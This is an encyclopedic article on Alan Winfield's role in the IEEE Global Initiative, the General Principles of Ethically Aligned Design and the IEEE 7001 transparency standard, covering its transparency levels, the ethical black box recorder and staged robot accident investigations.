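# Alan Winfield's role in the IEEE Global Initiative and Ethically Aligned Design

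## Who Alan Winfield is and how he came to the IEEE initiative

Alan Winfield (born 1956) is a British engineer and Professor Emeritus of Robot Ethics at the University of the West of England (UWE) in Bristol. In 2016 he joined the IEEE Global Initiative, a programme on the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence at the IEEE Standards Association. The association publishes technical standards for the engineering body IEEE, including the one behind Wi-Fi. Winfield co-chaired the committee that wrote the General Principles, the opening principles in the initiative's report *Ethically Aligned Design*. He also chaired the working group that drafted IEEE 7001, a transparency standard that grew out of the initiative. IEEE uses the term "autonomous and intelligent systems" for both physical robots, such as driverless cars, and software, such as medical diagnosis programs.

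Winfield was an engineer before he worked on ethics. He studied electronics at the University of Hull and wrote his doctoral thesis (1984) on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver repair a message corrupted in transmission. The same year he left a lectureship to found a company with his doctoral supervisor, Rodney Goodman, and build computers that ran the programming language Forth directly in hardware. UWE appointed him to a chair in electronic engineering in 1992, and he later co-founded the Bristol Robotics Laboratory there. He researched swarms of simple robots and, later, robots that hold a model of themselves, including some experimental "ethical" ones. He also spent years explaining robots to the public. He led a national engagement project, Walking with Robots, from 2006 to 2009, and then directed UWE's Science Communication Unit until 2016.

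### The Principles of Robotics and BS 8611

Before IEEE started its programme, Winfield had helped to write two sets of ethical guidance for roboticists. The first came out of a retreat on robotics in September 2010, where two British research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), brought together people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. Winfield co-organised the retreat, according to Elektor's *Ethical Robots and Robot Ethics*. The group drafted five principles and seven broader messages, and put them online in 2011.

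Their starting point was science fiction. Under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, a robot must not harm a human, must obey human orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Asimov addressed his laws to the robots. On his blog in May 2011, Winfield (2011) presented the new draft as a set of moral precepts for the people who research, design, make, supply and maintain them. The five principles, as Winfield gave them in *draft ethical principles of robotics*, come to this:

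1. Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design one solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply, as far as is practicable, with existing law and with rights such as privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
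4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not deceive vulnerable users in order to exploit them, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent.
5. For every robot there should be an identifiable person who bears legal responsibility.

Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who helped write the principles, explained the group's concern with responsibility in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016). She recalled that the academics present agreed that the greatest moral hazard was the charisma of robots and people's eagerness to identify with them. That confusion would allow a company or government to blame the machine. The second principle rules this out because if a robot cannot be responsible for anything, a human must be to blame for what it does.

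In 2010, "transparent" in the fourth principle meant that users should be able to tell they are dealing with a machine. Winfield's later IEEE work uses the word more broadly, to mean that someone can find out how and why a system acted as it did.

In 2012 Winfield joined a working group on robot ethics at the British Standards Institution (BSI). Its work led to BS 8611, *Robots and robotic devices*, a guide to the ethical design and use of robots that BSI published on 30 April 2016. Winfield described how it works in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*, a 2019 article in *Nature Electronics*. The guide adopts the EPSRC principles and adds ethical risk assessment, a procedure similar to the safety risk assessment that engineers already carry out. A designer goes through 20 ethical hazards and risks, identifies which of them the robot presents, and takes measures to reduce them. For each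 one, the guide suggests suitable measures and ways to check that they work. The hazards fall into four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, loss of trust, invasion of privacy, addiction and loss of employment.

Winfield conceded that the basic idea was old, since research ethics committees do much the same for experiments, but he thought applying it to robots was new. He helped draft BS 8611 and called it "almost certainly" the first explicit ethical standard in robotics, meaning one that addresses clearly stated ethical concerns and aims to remove, reduce or at least expose them. BSI replaced the 2016 edition with BS 8611:2023 in March 2023.

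### How IEEE makes a standard

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed way of making or doing something. Winfield pointed out that anyone who brushes their teeth relies on separate international standards for the toothbrush, the toothpaste and the quality of the tap water. Expert volunteers draft standards, and most are voluntary, so a company can ignore one unless a licensing authority or a customer insists on it.

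IEEE publishes three kinds of standards document, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE Standards Development Process* (2022). A "standard" in the strict sense contains mandatory requirements, a "recommended practice" describes the procedures IEEE prefers, and a "guide" describes alternative approaches without choosing firmly among them. Adopting a standard is voluntary, but anyone who claims to comply with it must meet its requirements. IEEE 7001 is a standard in this strict sense, whereas BS 8611 offers only guidance.

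The proposers of a new IEEE standards project need a standards committee to oversee it, and they must file a project authorization request that gives its title, scope, purpose and need. Under the rules in the IEEE Standards Association's *Initiating the Standards Development Process*, drafting may not begin until IEEE has approved the request. The project then carries a number starting with "P", such as P7001, until IEEE publishes the finished standard.

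A working group writes the draft, which takes from six months to more than three years. The IEEE Standards Association runs such groups under one of two methods, both of which give each voter one vote. Under the individual method, the voters are technical experts who represent only themselves. Under the entity method, they are organisations, such as companies, universities and government bodies.

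When the working group agrees on a draft, the draft goes to a ballot, which takes another six months to a year or more. The voters include people who expressed an interest in the standard but took no part in writing it. An individual ballot needs at least ten voters, each of whom must be a member of the Standards Association or pay a fee. A draft needs at least 75% approval. Even if it passes that level, objections from people who voted no and gave comments must be considered, according to IEEE (2023). A review committee then examines the result, and the Standards Board gives final approval. A published standard stays active for ten years.

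### The IEEE Global Initiative

Some accounts date the start of the initiative to late 2015, when discussions and ad hoc work began, and others to April 2016, when it was publicly launched. Adam Newman, a senior director at the Standards Association, gave both dates in a slide presentation, *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Newman, 2017). The IEEE Standards Association (2016) announced the launch in a press release of 6 April. The programme was then called "The Global Initiative for Ethical Considerations in the Design of Autonomous Systems". By December 2016 its name also included artificial intelligence, and by December 2017 the name was the IEEE Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems.

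Three officers ran the initiative. Raja Chatila, the chair, was a French roboticist who directed a robotics institute in Paris and had recently been president of IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society. Kay Firth-Butterfield, the vice-chair, was a British barrister and part-time judge who taught the law of artificial intelligence at the University of Texas. John Havens, the executive director, had been a public relations executive and, for fifteen years, a professional actor, and he wrote books on technology and wellbeing.

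Volunteers worked under the officers and an executive committee, in committees on topics such as law, personal data and autonomous weapons. Anyone could apply to join. The committees wrote *Ethically Aligned Design* and proposed new standards projects, according to an IEEE background note of December 2017. The proposals that IEEE approved became the P7000 series on ethical concerns, which includes P7001.

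The initiative belonged to Industry Connections, a Standards Association programme for incubating ideas that may later become standards. Unlike a standard, *Ethically Aligned Design* did not have to pass a ballot. The first version (IEEE, 2016) carries a notice in capital letters that it is not an IEEE standard, and a warning that committee members may not have reached final agreement on the content and that a name on a committee list is not an endorsement. The document alone is therefore not enough to credit any particular sentence in the General Principles to Winfield.

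More than a hundred people, most of them from North America and Europe, worked on the first version. Readers sent in over two hundred pages of comments, many of them objections that the text was too Western. By version 2, in December 2017, the initiative had more than 250 members, including new ones from China, Japan, Korea, Brazil and elsewhere, and about 400 other people had joined the P7000 working groups, according to IEEE's *Executive Summary* of that version.

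### Winfield's part in it

Winfield described the first year in a blog post, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016), two days after the report of the same name came out. IEEE's international reach attracted him. He wrote that earlier efforts in robot ethics had almost all been national, except for a European "roboethics roadmap" of 2006. He "jumped at the chance" when invited, and became co-chair of the General Principles committee. The participants met in The Hague at the end of August, but did most of the work by telephone and to "a very demanding timetable". They started from nothing and published a report within the year, which he thought would not have happened without Havens's energy.

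He praised the project's mix of people and its openness. He saw a likeness to the EPSRC principles in the mix, which included philosophers, lawyers and social scientists as well as engineers. It also included diplomats and officials, whom he considered essential if the work was to have influential advocates. He estimated that about 40% of the participants were women and said it should have been half. The committees were open, and anyone could reuse the text under a Creative Commons licence. The post is partly a recruiting notice and is warmer than a neutral history would be. The membership list of his own committee confirms the mix of professions but shows less of an international spread. Four of its sixteen members worked at the University of Cambridge, and the others included a United Nations official, a digital rights campaigner from the organisation Article 19 and a researcher at France's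 atomic energy commission.

Winfield's posts changed over the next two years. The lists that IEEE printed with each version of the report allow a fairly close dating.

| Edition | Chairs of General Principles | Winfield on the executive committee |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE, version 1 (December 2016) | Kay Firth-Butterfield, Alan Winfield | No |
| IEEE, version 2 (December 2017) | Alan Winfield, Mark Halverson | Yes |
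| IEEE, First Edition (March 2019) | Mark Halverson, Peet van Biljon | Yes |

Winfield therefore joined the executive committee during 2017 and gave up the co-chair sometime between December 2017 and March 2019. Halverson, an entrepreneur who had sat on the committee since the first version, provided continuity. The final wording of the General Principles came out while he and van Biljon were chairs, which matters for judging how much of the 2019 text is Winfield's work.

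Winfield also chaired the working group for P7001, a project IEEE had approved by December 2016. He remained in that post after his time as co-chair ended, until the project was published as IEEE Std 7001-2021. IEEE gave him a Special Recognition Award in 2021. He is now an emeritus professor at UWE, an honorary professor at the University of York, and an associate fellow of the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. He also chairs the advisory board of the Responsible Technology Institute at Oxford.

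## The General Principles of Ethically Aligned Design

The General Principles apply to every kind of autonomous and intelligent system, from driverless cars to chatbots. Winfield's committee published four in December 2016, and the number grew to five by December 2017 and eight by March 2019. The initiative's other committees each took a single subject, but Winfield's committee hoped, in the version 1 chapter, IEEE's *General Principles*, that the principles would "underpin and scaffold future norms and standards".

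| Version 1 (2016) | Version 2 (2017) | First Edition (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Human benefit | Human rights | Human rights |
| – | Well-being | Well-being |
| – | – | Data agency |
| – | – | Effectiveness |
| Transparency | Transparency | Transparency |
| Responsibility | Accountability | Accountability |
| Education and awareness | Awareness of misuse | Awareness of misuse |
| – | – | Competence |

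### Four questions in version 1

The 2016 chapter presents each principle as a question. Under human benefit, the committee asked how to ensure that systems do not infringe human rights, and under responsibility, how to ensure that they are accountable. Background and one or more "candidate recommendations" follow each question. IEEE said it used the word "candidate" to avoid implying that the proposals were final, and it took public comments until 6 March 2017. Winfield compared the document to the Requests for Comments, the open drafts in which engineers worked out how the internet would function.

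The committee wanted legislatures and courts to clarify who is liable when a system causes harm, and manufacturers to be able to prove why a system operates as it does. The education principle dealt with hacking and with companies that exploit vulnerable users. The committee suggested that police officers, who already give safety talks in schools, could run workshops on safe AI.

### The transparency principle

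Transparency had the most concrete recommendation of the four principles. The committee called a system transparent if people can find out "how and why the system made a particular decision" or, for a robot, took a particular action. It noted that different people, from the user of a robot to the investigator of an accident, need different levels of transparency.

Ethically Aligned Design argued that because AI systems are complex, users will struggle to understand what a system can and cannot do. This makes harm more likely and more severe, especially with a medical diagnosis program or a car's autopilot. After an accident, it is also hard to work out who was responsible if nobody can reconstruct what the system did, since many separate developers may have contributed to it.

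The committee's only recommendation here was to develop new standards that describe "measurable, testable levels of transparency". Assessors could then objectively determine a system's level of compliance, and designers could check their own work against the same levels during development.

The committee also suggested how designers might provide transparency. A care or domestic robot could have a "why-did-you-do-that button" that makes it explain the action it has just taken. Certification agencies could examine the algorithms and how the developers verified them. The robot could also store its sensor data and internal state securely for accident investigators, as an aircraft's flight data recorder does.

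IEEE approved the P7001 transparency project before version 1 came out. The First Edition describes P7001 as a response to this recommendation. If so, it must have been a response to the committee's unpublished drafts or discussions.

### Accident investigation and registration

Two further proposals would help people find out what a system did and who should be held responsible. Under the principle of human benefit, the committee wrote that if a system causes harm, it must always be possible to discover the root cause. It also recommended that governance frameworks, including standards and regulatory bodies, oversee accident investigation.

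Winfield later argued for such investigations under his own name. In *What's the worst that could happen?* (Winfield, 2019), he imagined an elderly woman whose care robot fails to call for help after she collapses. Doctors find bruises on her legs that suggest the robot ran into her. He wrote that her family would have to rely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn what happened, because no established processes existed for investigating robot accidents.

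Under the principle of responsibility, the committee proposed that producers or users of autonomous systems register them. Each registration would list the system's intended use, any training data, sensors, algorithms, outputs and optimisation goal (the quantity the system is designed to maximise or minimise).

By 2019 the committee had stated explicitly that the register should always make it possible to find out who is legally responsible for a system. The fifth EPSRC principle had contained much the same requirement in 2010. The proposal on accidents became weaker. The First Edition's recommendation on governance refers to "traceability" and omits accident investigation, although investigators are still among the people for whom systems should be transparent.

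### From questions to imperatives

In version 2, the committee made well-being a separate principle. IEEE argued that common measures of success, such as profit and occupational safety, leave out psychological, social and environmental factors. Four of the five principles were still worded as questions, while the one on well-being was a complaint about traditional measures of prosperity. Winfield described the set as questions or concerns rather than rules.

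The initiative planned to have its committees vote on which candidate recommendations to adopt in the final version. In the First Edition, the General Principles no longer use the word "candidate" and are written as statements. The committee now called them "imperatives" and wrote seven of the eight with the word "shall". For instance, developers "shall" provide evidence that a system is effective and "shall" guard against all potential misuses. In an IEEE standard, "shall" marks a mandatory requirement and "should" a recommendation. *Ethically Aligned Design* is not a standard, so using "shall" does not make its principles mandatory.

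The transparency principle is the exception because it uses the weaker verb "should" (the basis of a decision "should always be discoverable"). The committee did not explain the choice, but it conceded in the background text that a task a system performs non-deterministically "may defy simple explanation". This concession is hard to reconcile with the accountability principle, which requires systems to provide "an unambiguous rationale for all decisions made".

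The other additions deal with matters that the 2016 principles had hardly touched:

- **Effectiveness** is about measuring whether a system works. Developers should define suitable metrics, make the results available to users, safety certifiers and regulators, and allow for sampling error. For driverless cars, they should produce figures for a single vehicle and for a whole fleet.
- **Competence** concerns the operators, who may stop questioning a system as its decisions come to seem normal. Developers should specify what an operator needs to know, and build in safeguards such as limiting the functions open to a novice.
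- **Data agency** responds to the habit of clicking through consent forms without reading them. The committee wanted people to have a software agent that decides, case by case, who may process which of their data and for what purpose.

### How much of the text is Winfield's

Winfield co-chaired the committee for the first two versions. The First Edition lists him as "Founding Chair", although he had shared the post with Firth-Butterfield. Only seven of the committee's sixteen members in 2016 are among the 22 contributors listed in 2019.

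Anything more specific is inference, and the inference is strongest for transparency. In a June 2019 talk, Winfield said that he led P7001 and that it rested on the simple ethical principle that people should always be able to learn the reason for an AI's decision. This is very close to the committee's 2016 definition of transparency. His 2017 paper with Marina Jirotka argued for an "ethical black box", a version of the flight recorder, and the committee put the paper on the First Edition's reading list. The recommendation, with its levels, button and recorder, hardly changed between 2016 and 2019. But the talk and the paper both came after version 1, so although they show that Winfield held these views, he could have taken some of them from his colleagues.

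A smaller clue is in the education principle, whose only further reading in version 1 is a book on research communication by Clare Wilkinson and Emma Weitkamp. Both worked in the UWE unit that Winfield had directed.

Most of the later additions seem to have come from people other than Winfield. Havens co-chaired the initiative's committees on well-being and on personal data, the subjects of two of the new principles. Effectiveness and competence both appear in draft principles that The Future Society, a think tank, published in October 2017. Nicolas Economou, who wrote the commentary on that draft, was a member of the General Principles committee by 2019. He may well have brought the two ideas to the committee, though the match in subject and date does not prove it.

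Winfield and Halverson also co-wrote a short article, "Why Principles Matter", which, according to Winfield, explains the link between principles and standards. The committee had already presented its principles as scaffolding for standards in 2016, so the two chairs' article agrees with the collective text on this point.

### Criticism and what changed

In response to the complaint that version 1 was too Western, IEEE recruited more widely, commissioned a report from some of the newer members on AI ethics in their regions, and set up a committee on classical ethics. That committee's chapter in the First Edition covers Buddhist, Confucian, Ubuntu and Shinto traditions as well as Western philosophy. Other readers had asked for consistent definitions, so the initiative began a glossary. The General Principles still rest on international human rights law, but by 2019 the committee was asking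 for ways to apply legal obligations while allowing for diverse cultural norms.

Comments on version 2 are in IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*. IEEE posted them as they arrived and changed only the font and spacing. It did not attach replies, so readers can only infer whether a comment led to a later revision.

Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer at Thomson Reuters, objected to self-regulation. He wrote that it had failed in banking, pharmaceuticals and tobacco, and he wanted IEEE to acknowledge this and recommend unbiased third-party checks. In the First Edition, IEEE called for qualified agencies to certify systems, with public authorities taking part or in control. It also announced its own certification programme. This meets part of Nippoldt's demand, but a programme run by an engineering body is not obviously the independent check he had in mind.

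Emil Vlad, another engineer, raised a harder problem in a comment on a different chapter. People may be able to inspect every part of a system's design and still not understand it, as is already the case with deep neural networks. People often use AI for problems they can't solve themselves, and they may not understand the solution either. Vlad saw this as more a trade-off between risk and benefit than an ethical issue, provided that the people affected are informed and take part in the decision. His point matters for the committee's definition of transparency, which covers both how and why a system acted. A flight recorder can record a neural network's inputs and outputs without making clear why it produced those outputs. In the First Edition the committee extended "transparency" to include explainability and interpretability, but broadening the definition doesn't solve this problem.

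Vlad also observed that the principle on misuse barely mentioned safety. In his terms, security deals with intentional misuse and safety with the unintentional kind. The First Edition covers both by referring to "deliberate or accidental misuse". Vlad also wanted engineers to make ethically neutral products, like knives, and leave as much of the ethical responsibility as possible to the user, but the 2019 principle puts the duty to guard against misuse on the creators.

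Karen Rivoire, a human resources executive, thought a single page of questions would change behaviour more effectively than a full report. The committee had started with questions and was about to abandon them. Her advice has some merit, since a design team can work through a question in a meeting, but no team can fully carry out an instruction to "guard against all potential misuses".

Ethicists have objected more broadly that the AI principles of this period offer few specific recommendations and leave conflicts within ideas like fairness and privacy unresolved. The first objection does not apply to the transparency principle, which came with a specific recommendation and a standards project to carry it out, but the second is fair. A care robot's recorder, for example, would serve transparency by storing data about the person the robot looks after, while the data agency principle would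 give that person control over the data. The committee did not say which principle should take priority.

### Missing chapters and later editions

Three of the initiative's committees have no chapter in the First Edition. They covered autonomous weapons, extended reality (technologies such as virtual reality), and the safety of artificial general intelligence (future AI that is highly capable across many kinds of task). IEEE said the chapters were omitted for "timing reasons" and could appear later in *Ethically Aligned Design* or elsewhere, once they had passed review.

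Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, two organisations concerned with the risks of advanced AI, chaired the general intelligence committee. In version 1, their committee warned that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as systems grow more capable, and that safety may be difficult to add afterwards. The 2019 General Principles come closest to this warning when they recommend that systems always be subordinate to human judgment and control. The committee did not discuss how to keep a highly capable system subordinate.

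Some policymakers read the First Edition. According to IEEE, the European Commission's expert group on AI named *Ethically Aligned Design* as a major source of inspiration for its draft ethics guidelines. IEEE later produced a guide for businesses that draws on the 2019 principles. IEEE still listed the 2019 text as an active white paper in May 2025, and the standards catalogue GlobalSpec listed it as the most current version in June 2026.

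## The transparency standard IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 defines numbered levels of transparency for autonomous systems, so that an assessor can check how much people can find out about what a system did and why. Winfield explained the idea in *The infrastructure of life part 2*, published on Robohub in February 2017, soon after IEEE had approved the project. He started from what he called a "radical proposition", that people should be able to discover the reason for any decision an autonomous system makes. He then divided the people who might need to know into five groups and wrote that the project would set measurable levels of transparency for each.

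Winfield described the five groups as a work in progress, but they appear almost unchanged in the published standard. That makes them easier to credit to him than any sentence in the General Principles.

The working group had a 76-page draft by June 2020. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained how the draft worked and what was difficult about writing it. IEEE accepted the final text in December 2021, and Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022) published it the following March as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. The standard covers robots and software. According to IEEE, its scope includes machine learning and training data but not the transparency of one system to another.

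The draft defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a person. The information must be honest, be relevant to the causes of what the system did, and come in a form the person can understand. The definition includes designers because they have much of the relevant information, such as test records, which is not stored in the machine. "Explainability" is the part of transparency that non-experts can use.

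### Five groups of people

Information that is clear to one person may be useless to another. *LLM-FACETS*, a 2026 framework for evaluating language models, has a good example: an engineer can read the raw probabilities that a model assigns to words, but they mean nothing to a compliance officer who must certify that the model does not invent medical claims (*LLM-FACETS* (2026) calls this transparency "for someone"). IEEE 7001 deals with the problem by giving each of the five groups its own set of levels:

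- Users need to predict what a system will do. Someone who can ask a care robot "what would you do if I fell down?" can learn how far to rely on it.
- The public and bystanders share streets and workplaces with these systems. They need to know that they are dealing with a machine and whether it is collecting data about them.
- Safety certifiers have to judge whether a system works correctly and suits its purpose. They need specifications and test evidence, and at higher levels the source code or details of the training data.
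- Accident investigators need a record of events before the accident and, ideally, of the machine's internal decisions. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* gives the case of driverless cars whose simple recorders showed investigators what went wrong but not why.
- Lawyers and expert witnesses have to interpret the investigators' findings for a court or an insurer. They may also need evidence about the manufacturer, such as its quality management and any ethical risk assessment.

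### The levels

Early in the project, the working group chose a scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for every group. These are the levels for users and accident investigators, in the shortened version for robots that Winfield and colleagues published in 2021:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
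| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation as the manual | A log, with dates and times, of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs to its motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
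| 5 | Not defined | Tools to help investigators visualise the log |

The levels for investigators are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets levels 1 to 3, but the levels for users are not, so a designer could provide the interactive guide without the ordinary manual. For each level in both sets, the assessor decides, yes or no, whether the system demonstrably has the required property.

The working group had to decide whether a good present-day system should score well. It set level 1 at what a well-designed system already had or could easily be given, and made the higher levels progressively harder, some of which depended on methods still being researched.

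A system complies if it reaches level 1 for one group. This requires very little, and less than Winfield himself has called for. In 2017 he wrote that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without something like a flight data recorder, yet a robot with an adequate manual but no recorder can comply with the standard he went on to lead. Winfield and colleagues accept that stating only that a system complies would be misleading, and say that a proper description gives its level for each group. How high those levels should be depends on the harm the system could do, which designers can work out with the ethical risk assessment in BS 8611.

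### Assessing a robot teddy bear

Designers and assessors can use the standard to determine which levels of transparency an existing system reaches, in a System Transparency Assessment. They can also use it to set the levels that a planned system should reach, before or during its design, in a System Transparency Specification.

Winfield and colleagues demonstrated the transparency assessment on RoboTED, a fictional robot teddy bear. RoboTED has cameras for eyes, recognises faces, shuffles and crawls, and talks to children through a chatbot that runs on remote servers. An earlier ethical risk assessment had found physical hazards, such as tripping over the bear, and the psychological hazards that a child might become addicted to it or come to believe that it cares for them. It had also found that security was weak and that the bear had no data log, which would make an accident almost impossible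 to investigate. It recommended adding a recorder, and Winfield and colleagues scored the bear's transparency as if the manufacturer had done so.

| Group | RoboTED's level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | Parents get a manual that covers the risks and how to reduce them; parents and children get an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1 | The bear announces that it is a robot when it starts up or wakes |
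| Safety certifiers | 2 | It has a certificate under a European standard for electric toys, and certifiers can see how the maker validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | It has a data log |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | They can obtain the ethical risk assessment |

The bear cannot explain its behaviour, and its log doesn't record its decisions or the reasons for them. If the bear said something that distressed a child, investigators might be able to reconstruct the conversation but not find out why the chatbot gave that reply.

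The paper's other example is a specification for a hospital vacuum cleaner, planned by a fictional company called nextVac. The company aims for higher levels than RoboTED's for certifiers (level 3), investigators (level 3) and lawyers (level 4). It decides against "why" and "what if" functions for users because the robot will not learn and will have only a few behaviours, which lights and sounds can indicate. By the same reasoning, a talking toy with a chatbot would seem to need those functions more. But RoboTED's assessment only records what the bear has, while nextVac has to justify each level it leaves out of its specification.

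### The ethical black box

The levels for accident investigators depend on a recorder. Winfield had already proposed one with Marina Jirotka, a professor at Oxford, in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017). They argued that without a recorder, investigators could not establish how and why a robot caused an accident and the public was unlikely to trust robots. Winfield later said that the law should require these recorders in all robots and some AI systems.

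IEEE 7001 describes the recorder only in general terms. Level 3 also requires the log to follow an existing standard, but in 2021 there was none for robots in general. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a first draft of one for robots that interact directly with people. It is an open standard, free for anyone to read and use.

The draft sets out three types of record. One identifies the robot, its manufacturer and a named person responsible for it, with contact details. Another gives the number of records in the box and the dates they cover. The third holds data from the robot's operation: motor positions, sensor readings, sound, camera images, users' commands and the robot's replies. It can also hold a code and a reason for each decision. In the draft's example, a wheeled robot gets raised readings from two of its eight infrared sensors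 and logs a decision to turn left, with the reason "obstacle detected".

A typical box might log motors and short-range sensors every two seconds, save a camera image every ten, and log commands as they arrive. When its memory is full, it overwrites the oldest record. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so the box cannot affect what the robot does. This conflicts with one use Winfield and colleagues suggest for the box, which is to help a robot answer "why did you just do that?". They acknowledge in a footnote that the robot would then have to read its own box.

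The draft has some weaknesses as a basis for investigations. Every sensor, motor and decision field is optional, so a box could follow the draft without logging the decisions that IEEE 7001 requires at level 3. Each record ends with a checksum, a short code calculated from its contents, but the draft specifies a non-cryptographic type. It would reveal accidental corruption, but someone who altered a record could calculate a new checksum to match. Winfield (2022) called the draft incomplete in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* because it covered only the data and their format, and he asked for comments.

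### The staged accidents

RoboTIPS, an EPSRC-funded project led by Jirotka, tested the box by staging accidents and having people investigate them. Winfield had found almost no earlier research on how to investigate robot accidents.

The first scenario was the one he had imagined in 2019, in which a care robot fails to call for help after an elderly person collapses. In a pilot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in April 2022, five colleagues acted it out with a commercial humanoid robot called Pepper. Only the man who played the victim knew the whole story beforehand. Two colleagues from Oxford then inspected the scene, questioned the others and read the robot's log. The witnesses were not always reliable, but the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident. The project repeated the exercise in July with specialists in accident investigation and robot safety, who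 also got it right, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

In June 2023 the project moved on to a scenario about a toy, in which a software virus changed the behaviour of a robot dog and distressed a girl who had become attached to it. The team staged only the investigation, because it would have been unethical to simulate psychological harm to a child. The investigators used the dog's log and witness statements to find the cause of its misbehaviour.

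The team staged the third accident with an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps the wearer lift things, instead of the driverless cars Winfield had planned to use. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, by Winfield, Webb and colleagues, describes the accident in full. In February 2024 a volunteer played Paul, a warehouse worker who scuffles with a colleague, goes back to work against advice, and is hit by a falling box. The recorder logged twelve values once a second, covering muscle signals, the decisions that set off the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

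The investigators could not determine whether Paul had pushed his colleague. The log showed no arm movement at the time, but it lacked muscle sensor data because of a fault that day. In the case of the falling box, every reading had dropped to zero, and the investigators correctly concluded that the exoskeleton had lost power, which the team had arranged. They recommended a fail-safe to prevent the frame from freezing under load.

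Zeros could also have meant that the recorder had failed, so the team proposed a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is on and working. The investigators had trouble interpreting the log without an expert on exoskeletons, and regretted not reading it before they interviewed the witnesses.

These exercises are good evidence that a log helps, and they revealed practical problems that a design on paper would have missed. They are weaker evidence of how much a log helps, because the project did not report a comparison with investigators who had no log, and its own collaborators took part. Carl Macrae, who led the exoskeleton investigation, had co-written *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) with Winfield and Jirotka. A power cut is also fairly easy to find in a log, and it would be much harder to find out why a neural network chose one action over another.

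### Systems built on neural networks

Winfield and colleagues acknowledged in a 2021 paper that neural networks were a problem for the standard. The working group had discussed whether a system is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behaviour, and the paper leaves the question open. Emil Vlad had raised the same difficulty about *Ethically Aligned Design*.

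A company can still meet many of the levels with a large neural network, because those levels depend on documents and records. It can write a manual, make its chatbot identify itself as a machine, describe the training data and log every input and output. Developers vary a good deal in how much they disclose. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, rates the transparency of 39 language models from 13 providers, using 21 questions about the documentation that the EU's AI Act calls for. The scores ranged from 18 to 38 out of 42, with a mean of 26.9. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, scored highest. Because all 39 are language models, the gap probably reflects what their developers chose to publish more than how hard the models are to understand.

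The difficult levels are 3 and 4 for users and 4 for investigators, which call for reasons. In 2021 Winfield and colleagues judged the two user levels to be beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today's chatbots readily answer both "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if…?", but their answers are also generated text and may not match the process that produced the original output. A false explanation would fail the standard's definition of transparency, which requires honesty. However, the published levels require only that the robot have a function that gives an explanation, and they include no way to check whether the explanation is true.

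*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) tries to fill this gap. It describes P7001 as broader in scope than its own scoresheet but "fairly limited" on explainability, and it adds a heading for veracity, which covers how the system derives its explanations and how anyone can know that they correspond to the actual reason. The scoresheet also covers the system's confidence and further types of question, such as "why not?". The P7001 working group had recognised part of this problem, and some of its discussions were about whether an explanation is even desirable, since it is the system's own interpretation of events and could introduce errors that a plain log would not.

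Progress on robots and other machines that explain themselves has also been slow by one measure. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) reviews such systems using its own scale from 0 to 5. No implemented approach got past level 2, where a system recognises that its behaviour needs explaining and explains it unprompted. Level 5 requires adequate explanations of all behaviour, including hypothetical cases, for everyone concerned. That is far more than IEEE 7001 requires of a "what if" function, so levels on the two scales are not comparable.

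Winfield and colleagues answer that learning systems are worth assessing, especially when they score badly, because the assessment exposes what is missing. This is a good reason to assess systems that score badly, but a weaker one for systems that score highly because they give fluent explanations that nobody has verified.

### Safety and fairness

A high level shows that certain information is available to certain people, not that the system is safe or fair. They may well use that information to find that it is neither. For example, a loan program could give applicants the true reason for their rejection, but if that reason was their neighbourhood, the program would be transparent and quite possibly discriminatory. Similarly, RoboTED reaches level 2 for lawyers because a risk assessment exists, regardless of which risks were found. Winfield wrote in 2017 that transparency "on its own is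 not enough" and that public trust also requires accountability.

More transparency can do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which tools for explaining a model made data scientists over-confident in it. A 2019 article in IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine reports that in some studies of people working with robots, transparency caused misunderstandings and led people to draw unwanted conclusions about what a robot could do. Transparency can also conflict with privacy and security. An explanation from RoboTED might reveal something personal about the child who owns it, and keeping a system's workings secret is often a first defence against attackers. The highest level is therefore not always the best, which is another reason to choose levels after a risk assessment.

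### Use on real systems

RoboTED and the vacuum cleaner are fictional, so they illustrate the method but don't test it. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) reviews the standards for judging such systems and describes IEEE 7001's two procedures, but does not apply them to a system. The *MÖVE* scores are for real products, but they measure compliance with different criteria.

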